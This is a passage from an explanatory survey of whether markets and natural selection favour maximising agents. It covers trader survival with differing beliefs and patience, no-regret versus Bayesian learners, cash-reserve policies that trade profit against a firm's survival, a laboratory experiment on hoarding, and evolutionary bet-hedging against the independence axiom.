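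If Ann and Ben have the same beliefs and patience and differ only in caution, the right-hand side is constant and both survive. If Ben's portfolio grows more slowly than Ann's, he makes up for it by saving more. Comparing portfolios at equal savings rates leaves out this adjustment. A trader with square-root utility also cannot keep overbetting as he did against the bookmaker. When well-informed traders hold most of the wealth and total output is constant, the price of each claim is close to its true probability, so a risk-averse trader has almost no reason to gamble.

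Patience and accuracy combine into a survival index. For trader i it is

sᵢ = ln βᵢ − D(bᵢ),

where D(bᵢ) now measures how far his beliefs are from the truth. A trader whose index is below the highest one in the market vanishes. Suppose Ann correctly believes in a 60 per cent chance of rain and has a discount factor of 0.95, while Ben believes in 70 per cent and has a discount factor of 0.98. Ann's index is ln 0.95 = −0.051. Ben's is −0.020 − 0.023 = −0.043, so Ann vanishes and the price of the rain security settles at a mistaken 70 per cent of the total. Ben's error still costs him money. But if both have logarithmic utility, he consumes 2 per cent of his wealth each period and she consumes 5, and the difference more than covers his losses. Ann would need a discount factor above about 0.958 to prevail.

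If two traders have the same survival index, prices may never settle. Suppose the true probability of rain is 50 per cent, and two equally patient traders believe it is 40 per cent and 60 per cent respectively. The logarithm of their relative wealth is then a random walk with no trend. Each trader repeatedly comes close to owning all the wealth, and the price keeps moving between their beliefs.

The result also requires output to be bounded. Blume and Easley show that in a growing economy the shape of a trader's utility function again affects survival. For a trader with utility c^δ/δ, the index gains a term equal to δ times the growth rate of output. Suppose output grows by 2 per cent a period and two traders are equally patient. Ann has logarithmic utility (δ = 0) and correctly puts the probability at 60 per cent. Ben has square-root utility (δ = 0.5) and puts it at 55 per cent. Ben's false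 belief lowers his index by 0.005 a period, but the new term raises it by 0.010, so he takes over the market. His marginal utility falls more slowly as he gets richer, which makes him more willing to wait for the larger output of later periods. It also gives him the taste for risk that ruined the bettor's growth, but here that taste helps him survive despite his false belief.

The models discussed so far assume that traders' beliefs do not affect events. When they do, which belief is correct can depend on who holds the wealth. Norman gives an example with two states and two consumers, each of whom thinks a different state has a 60 per cent chance. The state favoured by wealth-weighted opinion then has a 60 per cent chance of occurring. The consumer who gains an early lead therefore tends to become right, and usually comes to dominate the market. Selection in this example amplifies early luck,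 because neither belief is correct independently of the distribution of wealth.

### Noise traders

Many financial economists doubt that markets remove irrational investors. They call people who trade on worthless information "noise traders". In 1990 Bradford De Long, Andrei Shleifer, Lawrence Summers and Robert Waldmann showed that noise traders could earn higher average returns than well-informed traders by taking more risk. But their model fixed the number of noise traders in advance, so it could not show whether noise traders survive.

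In 1991 the four economists argued that although almost every individual noise trader loses ground, a lucky few become so rich that noise traders as a group gain. The betting example shows why this argument is appealing and what is wrong with it. A stake of 38 per cent earns 7.7 per cent a round on average, against 4 per cent for the Kelly stake. After 200 rounds the average wealth of the heavier bettors is about 2.7 million times their starting wealth, against some 2,550 times for Kelly bettors. But more than half of that 2.7 million comes from bettors who get at least 154 heads in the 200 rounds, and fewer than one bettor in a million does.

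With infinitely many bettors, each with a separate coin, some would always be that lucky and the group would keep its average. With any fixed number, eventually none would be that lucky. Blume and Easley prove this in a similar model: the noise traders' combined share goes to one if the number of traders goes to infinity before time does, and to zero if the number stays fixed. They regard only the second calculation as relevant, since real markets have finitely many traders, but the first may be the better guide for a large population over a short period. The 1991 model took prices as given, so its noise traders never influenced the prices at which others could trade against them.

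### When some bets are unavailable

The argument from complete markets requires that accurate traders can bet against inaccurate ones. Blume and Easley construct a market with a single asset, where this is impossible. One buyer correctly expects the asset to double his money each period, while the other always expects it to triple his. Both have square-root utility and a discount factor of 1/√8, so the best fraction of wealth to save is the return a buyer expects divided by eight. The accurate buyer therefore saves two eighths of his wealth and the optimist three eighths.

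Both buyers' savings actually double each period, so the accurate buyer's wealth is multiplied by 0.5 and the optimist's by 0.75. If they start with equal wealth, the accurate buyer has less than 2 per cent of the total after ten periods. He has made no mistake, because given what he knows, saving more would make him worse off by his own standards. If he could buy a security that paid only when the asset doubled, the optimist would sell it to him at a low price. In a similar economy with such securities, the optimist's share of wealth shrinks towards zero instead.

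The example depends on the optimist's error making him save more. With logarithmic utility, the fraction saved does not depend on the expected return. Blume and Easley report Sandroni's finding that traders with logarithmic utility and correct beliefs have an advantage even in incomplete markets. More generally, patience and accurate beliefs do not guarantee survival in incomplete markets. Pablo Beker and Subir Chattopadhyay studied markets with only money and one risky asset, and found that some trader is typically driven out, but that beliefs do not determine which one.

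Researchers in evolutionary finance instead study which investment rules win, without making assumptions about preferences. Hens and Schenk-Hoppé (2003), in *Evolutionary Stability of Portfolio Rules in Incomplete Markets*, study assets that last for one period, with prices that depend on everyone's purchases. They find a single rule that can both resist and invade any other. An investor following it divides his wealth among the assets in proportion to their expected shares of total payoffs, so he puts three quarters of his wealth into an asset expected to provide three quarters of all payoffs. When the probabilities do not change over time, he can estimate these proportions by averaging past payoffs. He does not need a utility function or a forecast of prices.

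In *Globally Evolutionarily Stable Portfolio Rules*, Evstigneev, Hens and Schenk-Hoppé extend the result to long-lived assets that pay dividends. Among rules that keep a fixed proportion of wealth in each asset, only dividing wealth in proportion to expected dividends guarantees survival from every starting point. With Arrow securities, this rule becomes Ann's 60 to 40 split.

More elaborate optimisation may do worse. Hens and Schenk-Hoppé show that newcomers who hold some of every asset can invade a market of mean-variance optimisers, who trade off average return against variance as finance textbooks recommend. The optimisers are especially vulnerable if they leave an asset out, because its price then falls almost to zero and a newcomer who spends very little on it collects nearly its whole payoff.

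An investor who buys a slice of the whole market and saves at the same rate as everyone else keeps a constant share of total wealth, whoever else is trading. He is a satisficer of a kind, because he accepts the average return, yet selection cannot remove him. These results assume equal savings rates, so they do not show that a simple portfolio rule protects an investor against more patient rivals.

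### Traders who break the axioms

All traders in Sandroni's model maximise expected utility. In 2008, Scott Condie asked what happens when such traders meet ambiguity-averse ones, who dislike unknown odds. In his model, as Blume and Easley describe it, an ambiguity-averse trader considers several probability distributions possible and chooses the portfolio with the highest minimum expected utility across them. This rule violates the independence axiom.

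If total output is constant and the true distribution is among those he considers, the ambiguity-averse trader can survive by holding a riskless portfolio. Expected-utility maximisers with correct beliefs set prices at the true probabilities, so he has no reason to trade. But if total output varies, someone must bear the risk and earns a return for doing so. If the ambiguity-averse trader avoids the risk, he misses this return and falls behind. If he accepts it, he behaves like an expected-utility maximiser who believes the most pessimistic distribution he considers, which is wrong. In Condie's economy he vanishes either way, provided that the truth lies well inside the set of distributions he considers and expected-utility traders with correct beliefs are present. He does not affect prices in the long run, whether he survives or vanishes.

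Condie's conclusion does not apply to every departure from expected utility. Norman cites Ani Guerdjikova and Emanuela Sciubba's 2015 work on ambiguity aversion and Jaroslav Borovička's 2020 work on recursive preferences among studies in which traders with different beliefs can survive together. In the models behind the survival index, one function determines both how much risk a trader accepts and how willingly he postpones consumption. Recursive preferences let the two vary separately, so a trader's savings need no longer offset the effects of his portfolio in the same way. Whether a trader who breaks the axioms survives therefore depends on how doing so changes his savings and the risks he takes.

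### Learning the odds

Traders do not start out knowing the true probabilities, so whether they survive depends on how they learn. A Bayesian begins with a set of models, gives each a probability, and shifts probability towards the models that predicted best. Computer scientists have developed another approach, no-regret learning, which does not need to assume that any model is correct. In *Markets with Heterogeneous Agents*, Easley, Kolumbus and Tardos (2025) model a market for Arrow securities in which both kinds of learner trade. All traders reinvest all their wealth, try to maximise its growth rate, and ignore their own effect on prices.

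To measure a trader's regret after T periods, we look back for the fixed division of wealth that would have done best and subtract the logarithm of the trader's wealth from the logarithm of what that division would have produced. A no-regret learner keeps the average regret per period falling towards zero for any sequence of states. In this market regret also determines relative wealth. At every date T,

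ln(wealth of n / wealth of m) = R_m(T) − R_n(T) + the initial value,

where R is total regret. A trader survives only if his regret never exceeds a competitor's by more than some fixed amount.

Even someone who knows the true probabilities has some regret, because the best division in hindsight matches how often each state actually occurred. If 100 days with a 60 per cent chance of rain include 63 rainy ones, a division of 63 to 37 would have done better than 60 to 40. The expected difference approaches (S − 1)/2, where S is the number of states, so it stays bounded however long trading lasts.

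A Bayesian trader with a finite list of models does almost as well as one who knows the true model, provided it is on her list. Her wealth always equals the average of what she would have had by using each model alone, weighted by her initial probabilities. If she initially gave the true model a probability of one tenth, she will always have at least a tenth of the wealth she would have had by knowing it from the start.

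The best no-regret methods guarantee only that regret over T periods grows no faster than the logarithm of T. Regret per period becomes tiny, but total regret can still grow without limit. Easley and colleagues show that a learner whose regret keeps growing vanishes against this Bayesian. With two states, a typical regret would be half the logarithm of T, which makes the ratio of the learner's wealth to the Bayesian's fall as 1/√T. After 10,000 periods, that ratio would be roughly a hundredth of its initial value, up to a constant factor.

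The Bayesian loses her advantage if none of the theories she considers is true. Suppose the chance of rain is 60 per cent, and she considers only two theories, that the chance is 50 per cent and that it is 70 per cent. Weighting the two equally would produce the correct forecast. But evidence accumulates in favour of the 50 per cent theory, whose entropy relative to the truth is slightly lower, and she becomes certain of it. From then on she loses about 2 per cent a period relative to someone who knows the truth, and every no-regret learner eventually drives her out of the market, even though she satisfies Savage's axioms throughout.

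Smaller errors can take a very long time to matter. An error of one percentage point may reduce growth by as little as 0.0002 a period. Easley and colleagues derive a formula by which a Bayesian with this error would keep more than half the wealth for roughly 50,000 periods, or about 200 years of daily trading, against a rival whose regret after T periods is the logarithm of T. In one of their simulations, the true probability was 0.7 and the nearest model on the Bayesian's list was 0.8. The Bayesian held at least half the wealth for about half of the first 10,000 periods, but the no-regret learner held nearly all of it for almost the entire second half of a million-period run.

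Careless updating can also drive a trader out of the market. In another of their models, the truth is on the Bayesian's list, but she gives each new observation slightly too much or too little weight relative to her previous beliefs. The errors average zero, but old evidence still gradually loses weight, because multiplying by 1 − η and then by 1 + η gives 1 − η², which is less than one. Her beliefs never settle, and any learner who does converge to the truth drives her out. The theorem holds for any η above zero, but it gives no time scale. If η is 0.01, an observation takes about 14,000 periods to lose half its weight, so her forecasts would still rest on thousands of past observations and her loss per period could be extremely small.

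This contest is hard to describe as one between maximisers and satisficers, or even between Bayesians and others. One standard no-regret algorithm makes exactly the same investments as a Bayesian who starts by treating every possible probability as equally likely. Someone using it therefore acts as if maximising expected utility, even if they have no beliefs at all. They lose to a Bayesian who considers only a few probabilities, including the true one, because they have more possibilities to rule out, but they win if the Bayesian has left out the true one.

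Easley and colleagues also propose methods that reduce the danger of using a wrong list of models. One method adds a small amount, 1/t² in period t, to every model's weight after each update, so a model can recover if conditions change. While conditions stay the same, total regret remains bounded with high probability. An ordinary Bayesian's regret may grow in proportion to the number of periods, T, after a single change.

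Their other method starts with the Bayesian's investments while tracking how a no-regret algorithm would have done. If the Bayesian falls too far behind, the trader switches permanently to the algorithm. The allowed gap grows roughly as the square root of time, so ordinary bad luck rarely triggers the switch. If the truth is on the Bayesian's list, expected regret stays bounded, and the trader can survive beside one who knew the odds from the start. Otherwise, regret grows no faster than about √T. Like Winter's firms, this trader replaces a rule only when its results are no longer good enough.

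## Maximising profit and maximising the chance of survival

A bettor who follows the Kelly rule never goes broke, because he stakes a fraction of his wealth and so loses less as he gets poorer. A firm's losses may not shrink like this, because it owes the same rent after a bad year as after a good one. If it runs out of cash, it may have to close, whatever its prospects. Dutta and Radner (1999), in *Profit Maximization and the Market Selection Hypothesis*, modelled firms that face this danger and reached the opposite conclusion from Friedman. In their model, a firm that maximises profit is certain to fail eventually, while a firm that pays out less may last for ever.

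### Why the most profitable policy ends in failure

Each firm in the model has a cash reserve and random earnings. Annual earnings have mean m and variance s, and earnings are independent from one period to the next. The owner decides when to withdraw cash for himself and his investors. The firm fails when the reserve reaches zero.

Profit here means the expected total of all withdrawals, discounted at the interest rate r. Dutta and Radner considered defining profit as earnings instead, but a firm that maximised expected earnings would never pay any money out, since keeping every dollar postpones failure. Nelson and Winter equate profit with earnings, and Dutta and Radner accept that a fully rational version of their model would select profit maximisers.

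Suppose a firm earns $1 million a year on average, with a standard deviation of $3 million, and the interest rate is 5 per cent. A dollar withdrawn is worth a dollar. A dollar left in the reserve may save the firm and all its later payouts, so it is worth more when the reserve is low. In this example the first dollar in an empty reserve is worth about $3.80, and a dollar added to $6 million is worth $1.34. At $12 million an extra dollar is worth exactly a dollar, and beyond that it buys so little safety that the owner does better to take it now. The most profitable policy is therefore to withdraw nothing while the reserve is below $12 million and to withdraw everything above that level. Dutta and Radner call the level a barrier and derive a formula for it:

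b* = 2 ln(λ/θ) / (λ + θ),

where θ and −λ are the positive and negative solutions of ½sx² + mx − r = 0. Waiting costs more at a higher interest rate, so the barrier is lower. At 10 per cent it would be $7.4 million.

A long enough run of losses will exhaust any capped reserve. The chance of such a run in a given decade may be small, but the cap keeps it above some positive minimum. If that minimum is 5 per cent, the chance of lasting n decades is at most 0.95ⁿ, which approaches zero as n grows. In the example, a firm that starts with $12 million lasts 48 years on average. At 10 per cent interest, a firm that starts at the lower barrier lasts about 11 years.

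If the owner withdraws a steady $0.5 million a year instead, the reserve grows by half a million a year on average, and it takes ever larger losses to exhaust it. The chance of failure then falls fast enough for the firm to have some prospect of escaping altogether. For instance, if the chance were a quarter in the first decade and halved in every later one, the firm would last for ever with a probability of 58 per cent. For a firm that starts with a reserve y and withdraws at a constant rate w below its mean earnings, the probability is

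1 − exp(−2(m − w)y/s).

If w equals or exceeds mean earnings, the firm is certain to fail. The table applies these formulas to the example firm, which starts with $6 million.

| Withdrawals | Present value of payouts | Chance of lasting for ever |
|---|---|---|
| Everything above a reserve of $12 million | $13.4 million | 0 |
| $0.9 million a year | $9.1 million | 12 per cent |
| $0.5 million a year | $6.5 million | 49 per cent |
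| $0.25 million a year | $3.6 million | 63 per cent |

In a more general version of the model, the owner also chooses among projects with different means and variances. When the reserve is nearly empty, a profit-maximising owner picks the project with the highest ratio of mean to variance, as an owner who cared only about survival would. As the reserve grows, he accepts more variance for a higher mean. He is certain to fail because he pays out cash above the barrier, not because he chooses projects recklessly.

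Individuals face a similar trade-off. Dutta (1991), in *Bankruptcy and Expected Utility Maximization*, considers a person choosing between activities that differ in the mean and variance of their earnings and in the utility they give her directly (a badly paid job may be pleasant, for example). If she wants only to avoid ruin, and does not discount the future, she should always choose the activity with the highest ratio of mean to variance, however rich she is. If she maximises expected lifetime utility, she will accept a higher variance or a lower mean as she gets richer. Suppose two activities both earn 1 a year on average, with variances of 4 and 8. Someone who starts with wealth of 10 has a 0.7 per cent chance of ruin if she always chooses the first and an 8 per cent chance if she always chooses the second. If she starts with 20, the chances are 0.005 and 0.7 per cent. Dutta proves that,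 except where the two aims coincide, the survival maximiser's risk of ruin becomes negligible relative to the utility maximiser's as initial wealth increases. The utility maximiser gets something she values in return for the extra risk, so she is not making a mistake.

### Why investors finance firms that do not maximise

Friedman's defenders can reply that cautious firms will never get started, because investors will fund the firms that offer the highest returns. Dutta and Radner therefore add a capital market in which investors care only about expected discounted payouts. If the market return equals the highest return any firm can offer, investors finance only profit maximisers, and every firm they finance eventually fails.

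Dutta and Radner think a lower market return is more realistic. Projects differ in quality, and the best ones may not be able to absorb all of investors' money. The return then falls until weaker projects can also attract funding, and the owner of a better project can provide that return without maximising profit. Suppose investors want payouts worth $1.05 for each dollar they put in. Each firm in the table needs $6 million, so it must offer payouts worth at least $6.3 million. The firm that withdraws $0.5 million a year offers enough, but the one that withdraws $0.25 million does not. Competition for capital removes the most cautious firms but allows moderately cautious ones to remain.

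In one of Dutta and Radner's examples, the owner pays his investors exactly what a profit maximiser would have paid them but leaves his own share in the firm. With the figures above, investors would receive 47 per cent of each withdrawal a maximiser would make, and the other 53 per cent would stay in the reserve. If the firm has ever reached the barrier, it still has cash on the day the maximiser would have failed. From then on it pays out at a steady rate below its mean earnings. The owner bears the whole cost of the extra safety, so investors have no reason to object.

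Suppose that every year ten profit maximisers and ten cautious firms, which withdraw $0.5 million, start up with $6 million each. The maximisers last 42 years on average, so their number levels off at about 420. The cautious group gains about five firms a year that never fail. After a century there are some 550 cautious firms and 370 maximisers. After a thousand years there are about 4,900 cautious firms, and maximisers make up 8 per cent of all firms. The maximisers' share approaches zero over time, which is Dutta and Radner's second main result. The imbalance appears much sooner among old firms. Maximisers would make up only about 2 per cent of the firms that had reached the age of 200.

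### How much depends on the assumptions

The theorem requires decreasing returns, meaning that an extra dollar of capital raises mean earnings by less than the interest rate. Otherwise, as Dutta and Radner note, maximum profit is either infinite or zero. A young firm that can still expand profitably may have no reason to cap its capital, so the argument applies to it only once those opportunities run out.

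Owners must also be able to withdraw cash quickly. Radner (1996), in *Profit Maximization with Bankruptcy and Variable Scale*, shows that a profit maximiser may survive for ever if a limit keeps the rate of withdrawal below mean earnings, because the reserve can then drift above the barrier. A loan contract that restricts dividends might impose such a limit.

Refinancing is a more serious difficulty. The example firm has the same prospects after a run of bad luck as before it. With $12 million of new cash, its future payouts would be worth $20 million, so investors gain by rescuing it unless the rescue costs more than $8 million on top of the new cash. That is eight years of average earnings, and legal and advisory fees seem unlikely to be so high. Dutta and Radner reply that refinancing may become more expensive each time, until scrapping the firm is the better choice. If the cost does not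 rise, a profit maximiser worth rescuing once is worth rescuing every time, so it survives. Dutta and Radner also suggest that investors who cannot observe a manager's skill or effort may do well to dismiss him once losses reach a certain level. In that case selection removes managers who maximise profit, though the firm may continue under someone else.

Imitation weakens the argument only if it is immediate. If everyone can copy the best technology at once and without limit, investors have no reason to finance anyone who does not maximise. If copying takes time, some firms are more productive than others in the meantime, and the owners of the more productive firms can be cautious and still stay in business.

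Takeovers threaten the cautious firms. Suppose one of them has accumulated $50 million and still pays out $0.5 million a year. Those payouts are worth at most $10 million. A buyer who switched to the profit-maximising policy could take out $38 million immediately and keep a firm worth another $20 million. Dutta and Radner reply that takeovers are costly, and that the threat may limit hoarding without ending it. But if the threat keeps a firm's reserve below some fixed level, it too is certain to fail, for the same reason as the profit maximiser.

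The cautious firms would still outnumber the maximisers, because a higher cap makes a firm last much longer. Starting with $6 million, a firm that caps its reserve at $24 million lasts about 680 years on average, against 42 years for the maximiser. The cautious firm's payouts are worth $9.3 million, enough to satisfy investors. If equal numbers of each start up every year, there will eventually be about 16 cautious firms for every maximiser. The weaker claim, that most survivors are not maximisers, therefore doesn't require any firm to last forever, but it does require start-up rates and conditions to stay the same for centuries.

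### Counting firms or counting wealth

Dutta and Sundaram (2001), in *Survival and the Art of Profit Maximization*, model two populations whose members repeatedly meet at random. Whether an agent goes bankrupt in an encounter depends on the agents' strategies and wealth. Members of one population maximise expected profit from each encounter, and members of the other maximise the probability of surviving it. Neither population's share of all agents falls to zero. The survival maximisers always make up more than half of all agents, and their share can come arbitrarily close to one. Yet the profit maximisers hold at least half of the wealth, and their share of it can also approach one.

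Profit maximisers can own most of the wealth even when they are a minority of the survivors. Suppose that 100 profit maximisers and 100 survival maximisers each have $1. In each round, every remaining profit maximiser takes a bet that is equally likely to triple his money or bankrupt him, and the survival maximisers decline it. After two rounds, about 25 profit maximisers remain with $9 each. They are a fifth of the population but own 69 per cent of the wealth. They are unlikely to last in this example, since on average fewer than one remains after seven rounds. But in Dutta and Sundaram's model, where agents interact, the profit maximisers persist.

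Whether to count firms equally or weight them by their resources depends on the question. In Dutta and Sundaram's economy, a firm picked at random from a business register will probably be a survival maximiser. To predict investment or prices, however, firms should be weighted by their resources. The market selection hypothesis is also about resources, so Dutta and Sundaram's result partly supports Friedman, although profit maximisers' half share of wealth is far from complete control of the market.

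In Dutta and Radner's model, the surviving cautious firms do better by both measures if we count only the cash inside firms, because their reserves keep growing. But the maximisers paid money out to their owners, who may have spent it, or saved it and become richer than the owners of the surviving firms. The model does not track money after it leaves the firm, so it does not show which owners end up better off.

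A survival maximiser is not a satisficer, since she wants the highest possible chance of survival. Like Borch's decision maker who wants to avoid bankruptcy, she counts as an expected-utility maximiser. The firm that pays out $0.5 million a year maximises neither profit nor its chance of survival, which would rise from 49 to 74 per cent if it paid out nothing. Its owner might be a satisficer who regards $0.5 million as enough, or might be maximising some mixture of income and safety.

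Dutta and Radner do not specify the surviving firms' objectives, and they stress that firms that do not maximise profit may still be maximising something else. Their argument shows how a satisficer can outlast a profit maximiser, but it does not show that satisficers have any advantage over an expected-utility maximiser who values the firm's survival enough.

### An experiment with a cash reserve

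Dutta and Radner's second result also requires that some owners hold back more cash than would maximise profit. Ryan Oprea's *Survival versus Profit Maximization in a Dynamic Stochastic Experiment* (2014) tested whether people do this in a laboratory. Each subject had an account that started with 40 points and moved up or down by a fixed amount five times a second, with upward moves slightly more likely. Before each of 40 periods, the subject chose a threshold, and the computer paid out any cash above it. An account that ran out of cash stayed empty for the rest of the period.

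At every move there was also a small chance that the period would end and any cash left in the account would disappear. This gave subjects a reason not to wait, as the interest rate does in the theory. They earned 5 cents for each point they withdrew beyond 30 in a period and nothing for keeping the account alive.

A threshold of about 7 points maximised expected earnings in both main treatments, but the treatments differed in how often accounts with that threshold survived. In one, they usually survived until the period ended, and subjects moved decisively towards the threshold. In the other, they survived only 15 per cent of the time, and subjects persistently kept too much cash, which improved their chances of survival but reduced their earnings.

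Oprea's supplement to the paper shows that ordinary risk aversion cannot explain this hoarding. Only the cash left in the account is at risk, so someone who dislikes uncertain earnings should withdraw more of it. Oprea calculates that in the low-survival treatment a moderately risk-averse subject would choose a threshold of about 4, and an extremely risk-averse one would withdraw everything at once. The typical subject's hoarding made earnings lower on average and more variable.

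Subjects still set the threshold too high when they had more feedback. In an additional treatment, 23 subjects each chose one threshold for four separate accounts. At the best threshold of 10.8, each account had a one-in-three chance of surviving, and at least one of the four survived about 80 per cent of the time. After nearly 50 periods the median threshold was still 23, compared with 24.5 in a group of 11 subjects with a single account. The difference was not statistically significant.

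Another 159 subjects could change their thresholds during a period. When survival and profit were compatible, the median threshold settled near the best one, whether that was 11 or 22. When they conflicted, subjects chose similar thresholds in both cases, far above the best one. Bankruptcy affected how subjects adjusted their thresholds even after Oprea controlled for what they had withdrawn. He concludes that they were biased towards survival and probably treated staying in business as a sign of success.

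Subjects who could adjust their thresholds may also have wanted to avoid boredom, since if they went bankrupt they had nothing to do until the next period. Oprea's main design removes this motive, because subjects made no further decisions during a period whether or not they survived.

Selection could not operate in the experiment, because bankrupt subjects returned with a full account in the next period. The experiment shows that some people hoard cash even without competitive pressure, so owners do vary in the way Dutta and Radner assume. But these subjects' thresholds also capped their accounts, so with unlimited time they too would have run out of money, though later than subjects who chose the best threshold.

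## Whether natural selection produces expected-utility maximisers

If animals inherit their way of choosing from their parents, the way that leaves the most descendants will spread. Robson (1996), in *A biological basis for expected and non-expected utility*, showed that the survivors will maximise expected utility, with offspring as the measure of utility, for some risks but not for others. The result depends on whether a risk affects each member of a type separately or all of them at once.

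### Independent risks

Suppose animals live for one season, reproduce without a mate, and pass on their way of choosing unchanged. Members of a cautious type leave 2.1 offspring each on average, whatever happens. Members of a gambling type leave either 1 or 4, with equal probability. If each gambler's luck is independent of the others', about half of a large population of gamblers will have one offspring and half will have four, so the type multiplies by about 2.5 each season. If the two types start out equally common, there will be about 33 gamblers for every cautious animal after 20 seasons. No population can grow like this for long, but a shortage that cuts both types by the same proportion leaves their shares unchanged.

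The same reasoning applies to gambles over food. Let f(x) be the average number of offspring that an animal leaves after eating x units. When risks are independent, the type that chooses the gamble with the highest expected value of f(x) grows fastest. This is the expected-utility formula with f in place of u, so the animals behave as if they were maximising expected utility. If f(x) is the square root of x, for instance, 5 units for certain produce 2.24 offspring on average, while an equal chance of 1 or 9 units produces 2. Selection then favours caution about food, although variation in the number of offspring does no harm in itself.

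This result is compatible with the earlier finding that a bettor who maximises his average return can ruin himself. Collins (2024), in *The psychological and genes' eye view of ergodicity economics*, discusses such a bet, which raises wealth by 50 per cent on heads and cuts it by 40 per cent on tails. Suppose instead that the bet determines offspring, so that an animal leaves 1.5 on average after heads and 0.6 after tails, while members of a rival type always leave one. If each animal has its own toss, the gambling type grows by 5 per cent a generation and takes over. A lucky bettor exposes his whole enlarged fortune to the next toss, whereas each offspring of a lucky parent gets its own toss. Collins argues that a gene with copies in many bodies receives the average result, which no single bettor can rely on.

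### Risks shared by a whole type

If the same weather affects all the gamblers, each leaves 4 offspring in a good season and 1 in a bad one. A good season and a bad one together multiply their number by 4, the same growth as doubling every season, which is less than the cautious type's factor of 2.1. After 100 seasons, half of them good, there will be fewer than one gambler for every hundred cautious animals.

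The general formula combines both kinds of risk. Let p(s) be the probability of an environmental state s, such as a wet year, and let r(s) be the average number of offspring that members of a type leave in that state. The type's long-run growth rate is

G = Σ p(s) · ln r(s).

Independent risks average out within r(s) before we take the logarithm, but shared risks make r(s) differ between states. Because the logarithm rises less and less steeply, this variation between states lowers G, while variation among individuals within a state does not.

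If all risk is shared, the formula is still an expected utility, with the logarithm of offspring as the utility function. Sinn (2003), in *Weber's Law and the Biological Evolution of Risk Preferences*, claims that selection makes every other preference vanishingly rare compared with this one. Okasha (2011), in *Optimal Choice in the Face of Risk*, objects that the result holds only when all risk is shared. Most animals face both shared and individual risks, since a harsh winter may kill a whole population while predators take its members one at a time. When risks are mixed, no utility function of an animal's own offspring always ranks gambles correctly, because two gambles can offer an individual the same chances and still lead to different growth rates.

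Robson found an example in which selection favours a gamble that looks worse. In the shared gamble, one coin toss decides whether everyone leaves 9 offspring or everyone leaves 1. In the independent gamble, each animal has its own toss and leaves either 8.5 or 1. An individual that wants more offspring should take the shared gamble, because the odds and the bad outcome are the same and the good outcome is better. But in the long run, a type that takes the shared gamble multiplies by 3 each generation (the square root of 9 × 1), while a type that takes the independent gamble multiplies by 4.75 (the average of 8.5 and 1). If the two types start out equally numerous and the shared toss comes up good in five of the first ten generations, the type that takes the independent gamble will then be about a hundred times as numerous as the other.

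These choices violate the independence axiom. Under this axiom, if 9 offspring are better than 8.5, then an even chance of 9 or 1 must be better than an even chance of 8.5 or 1. Selection favours animals that choose the opposite.

### Types that randomise

Selection can also favour choosing at random. In *The Origin of Behavior*, Brennan and Lo (2011) model animals that choose once between two actions, each of which succeeds only in certain conditions. Suppose 70 per cent of years are wet, and animals must settle on a hillside or a riverbank before they know what the year will bring. On the hillside, they leave three offspring in a wet year and none in a dry one. On the riverbank, which floods in wet years, they leave three in a dry year and none in a wet one.

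The hillside offers an individual 2.1 offspring on average and the riverbank 0.9. But a type that always chooses the hillside dies out in the first dry year, and its chance of lasting ten years is under 3 per cent. If each member of a type chooses the hillside with probability h, the type multiplies by 3h in wet years and by 3(1 − h) in dry ones. Its growth rate is then

G = 0.7 ln(3h) + 0.3 ln(3(1 − h)),

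which is highest at h = 0.7.

| Chance of choosing the hillside | Average offspring per animal | Long-run growth factor |
|---|---|---|
| 50 per cent | 1.50 | 1.50 |
| 70 per cent | 1.74 | 1.63 |
| 90 per cent | 1.98 | 1.40 |
| 100 per cent | 2.10 | 0 |

Biologists call this randomising bet-hedging. An expected-utility maximiser never has a positive reason to do it, because the expected utility of a mixture lies between those of its options. If the hillside is better for the individual than the riverbank, the independence axiom implies that the hillside for certain is better than a 70 to 30 lottery between them. Yet the type whose members use the lottery outgrows all the others in the table.

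The best mixture need not match the probabilities. If animals in the wrong habitat still leave one offspring, the best probability of choosing the hillside rises to 90 per cent. If one habitat is good enough, randomising stops being useful. In Brennan and Lo's model, a type should always choose action a if the ratio of b's offspring to a's averages less than one. A type that can forecast the weather should also stop randomising, because always settling in the right habitat would multiply its numbers by 3 every year instead of 1.63. When risks are independent, the fastest-growing type always picks the option with the higher average number of offspring.

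Brennan and Lo use the model to explain probability matching, which has long puzzled psychologists. People who are asked to guess the tosses of a coin that lands heads 70 per cent of the time tend to guess heads about 70 per cent of the time. They are then right in only 58 per cent of cases, but would be right in 70 per cent if they always guessed heads. Researchers have reported similar behaviour in ants, bees, fish, pigeons and primates. The model shows how this tendency could have spread. It does not show that these species' ancestors faced shared risks severe enough to spread it, and the guessing experiments do not threaten a whole type with extinction.

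### The genotype as the maximiser

One way to defend expected utility is to treat the genotype, the set of genes that members of a type share, as the chooser instead of the individual. For the genotype, a 70 to 30 mixture involves no randomness. It places 70 per cent of the genotype's copies on the hillside and 30 per cent on the riverbank, just as a Kelly investor divides wealth between securities in proportion to the probabilities of rain and dry weather. The genotype with the highest expected logarithm of its number of copies spreads, and this criterion satisfies all the axioms. In Robson's example, too, the independent gamble almost certainly gives a large genotype 4.75 copies per member, which is worth much more on a logarithmic scale than an even chance of 9 or 1.

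This defence preserves the mathematics of expected utility by applying it to the genotype, which has no preferences and makes no decisions. The animal that does choose, and whose behaviour economists and psychologists can observe, still violates the independence axiom.

Curry offered a different defence in 2001, which Okasha traces to earlier work by Alan Grafen and John McNamara. On this account, the individual maximises expected utility, but its utility depends on how many offspring it has relative to the population average. If 70 per cent of animals are on the hillside, the average is 2.1 offspring in wet years and 0.9 in dry ones. The expected ratio of an animal's offspring to the average is then 0.7 × 3/2.1 = 1 on the hillside and 0.3 × 3/0.9 = 1 on the riverbank. Neither habitat is better, so choosing between them at random violates no axiom. If 80 per cent chose the hillside, the expected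 ratios would be 0.875 there and 1.5 on the riverbank, so an animal that cared about relative success would strictly prefer the riverbank.

McNamara had shown that the same behaviour can be represented by distorted probabilities. On this account, an animal maximises its own expected offspring, but weights each state by its probability divided by the population's average number of offspring in that state. Offspring therefore count for more in years when others have few. Here the weights are 0.7/2.1 for wet years and 0.3/0.9 for dry years, which are equal, so the animals behave as if wet and dry years were equally likely, although 70 per cent of years are wet.

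Curry's way of redescribing the outcomes is less arbitrary than most, because a type's share of the population depends on how many offspring it has relative to the average. Okasha concludes that Robson and Curry do not contradict each other. A selected organism may count as a rational agent when its outcomes include how others fare and not when they include only its own offspring.

Okasha doubts, however, that many organisms could keep track of their relative success. Selection has produced something similar in people, who care about their relatives' welfare as well as their own, but an animal can recognise its relatives more easily than it can work out a population's average number of offspring. He therefore thinks it quite plausible that selection produces creatures that violate expected utility theory. He cites experiments by John Kagel, Raymond Battalio and Leonard Green in which rats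 violated the independence axiom in much the same ways as people, but admits that nobody has yet shown that selection would produce those particular violations.

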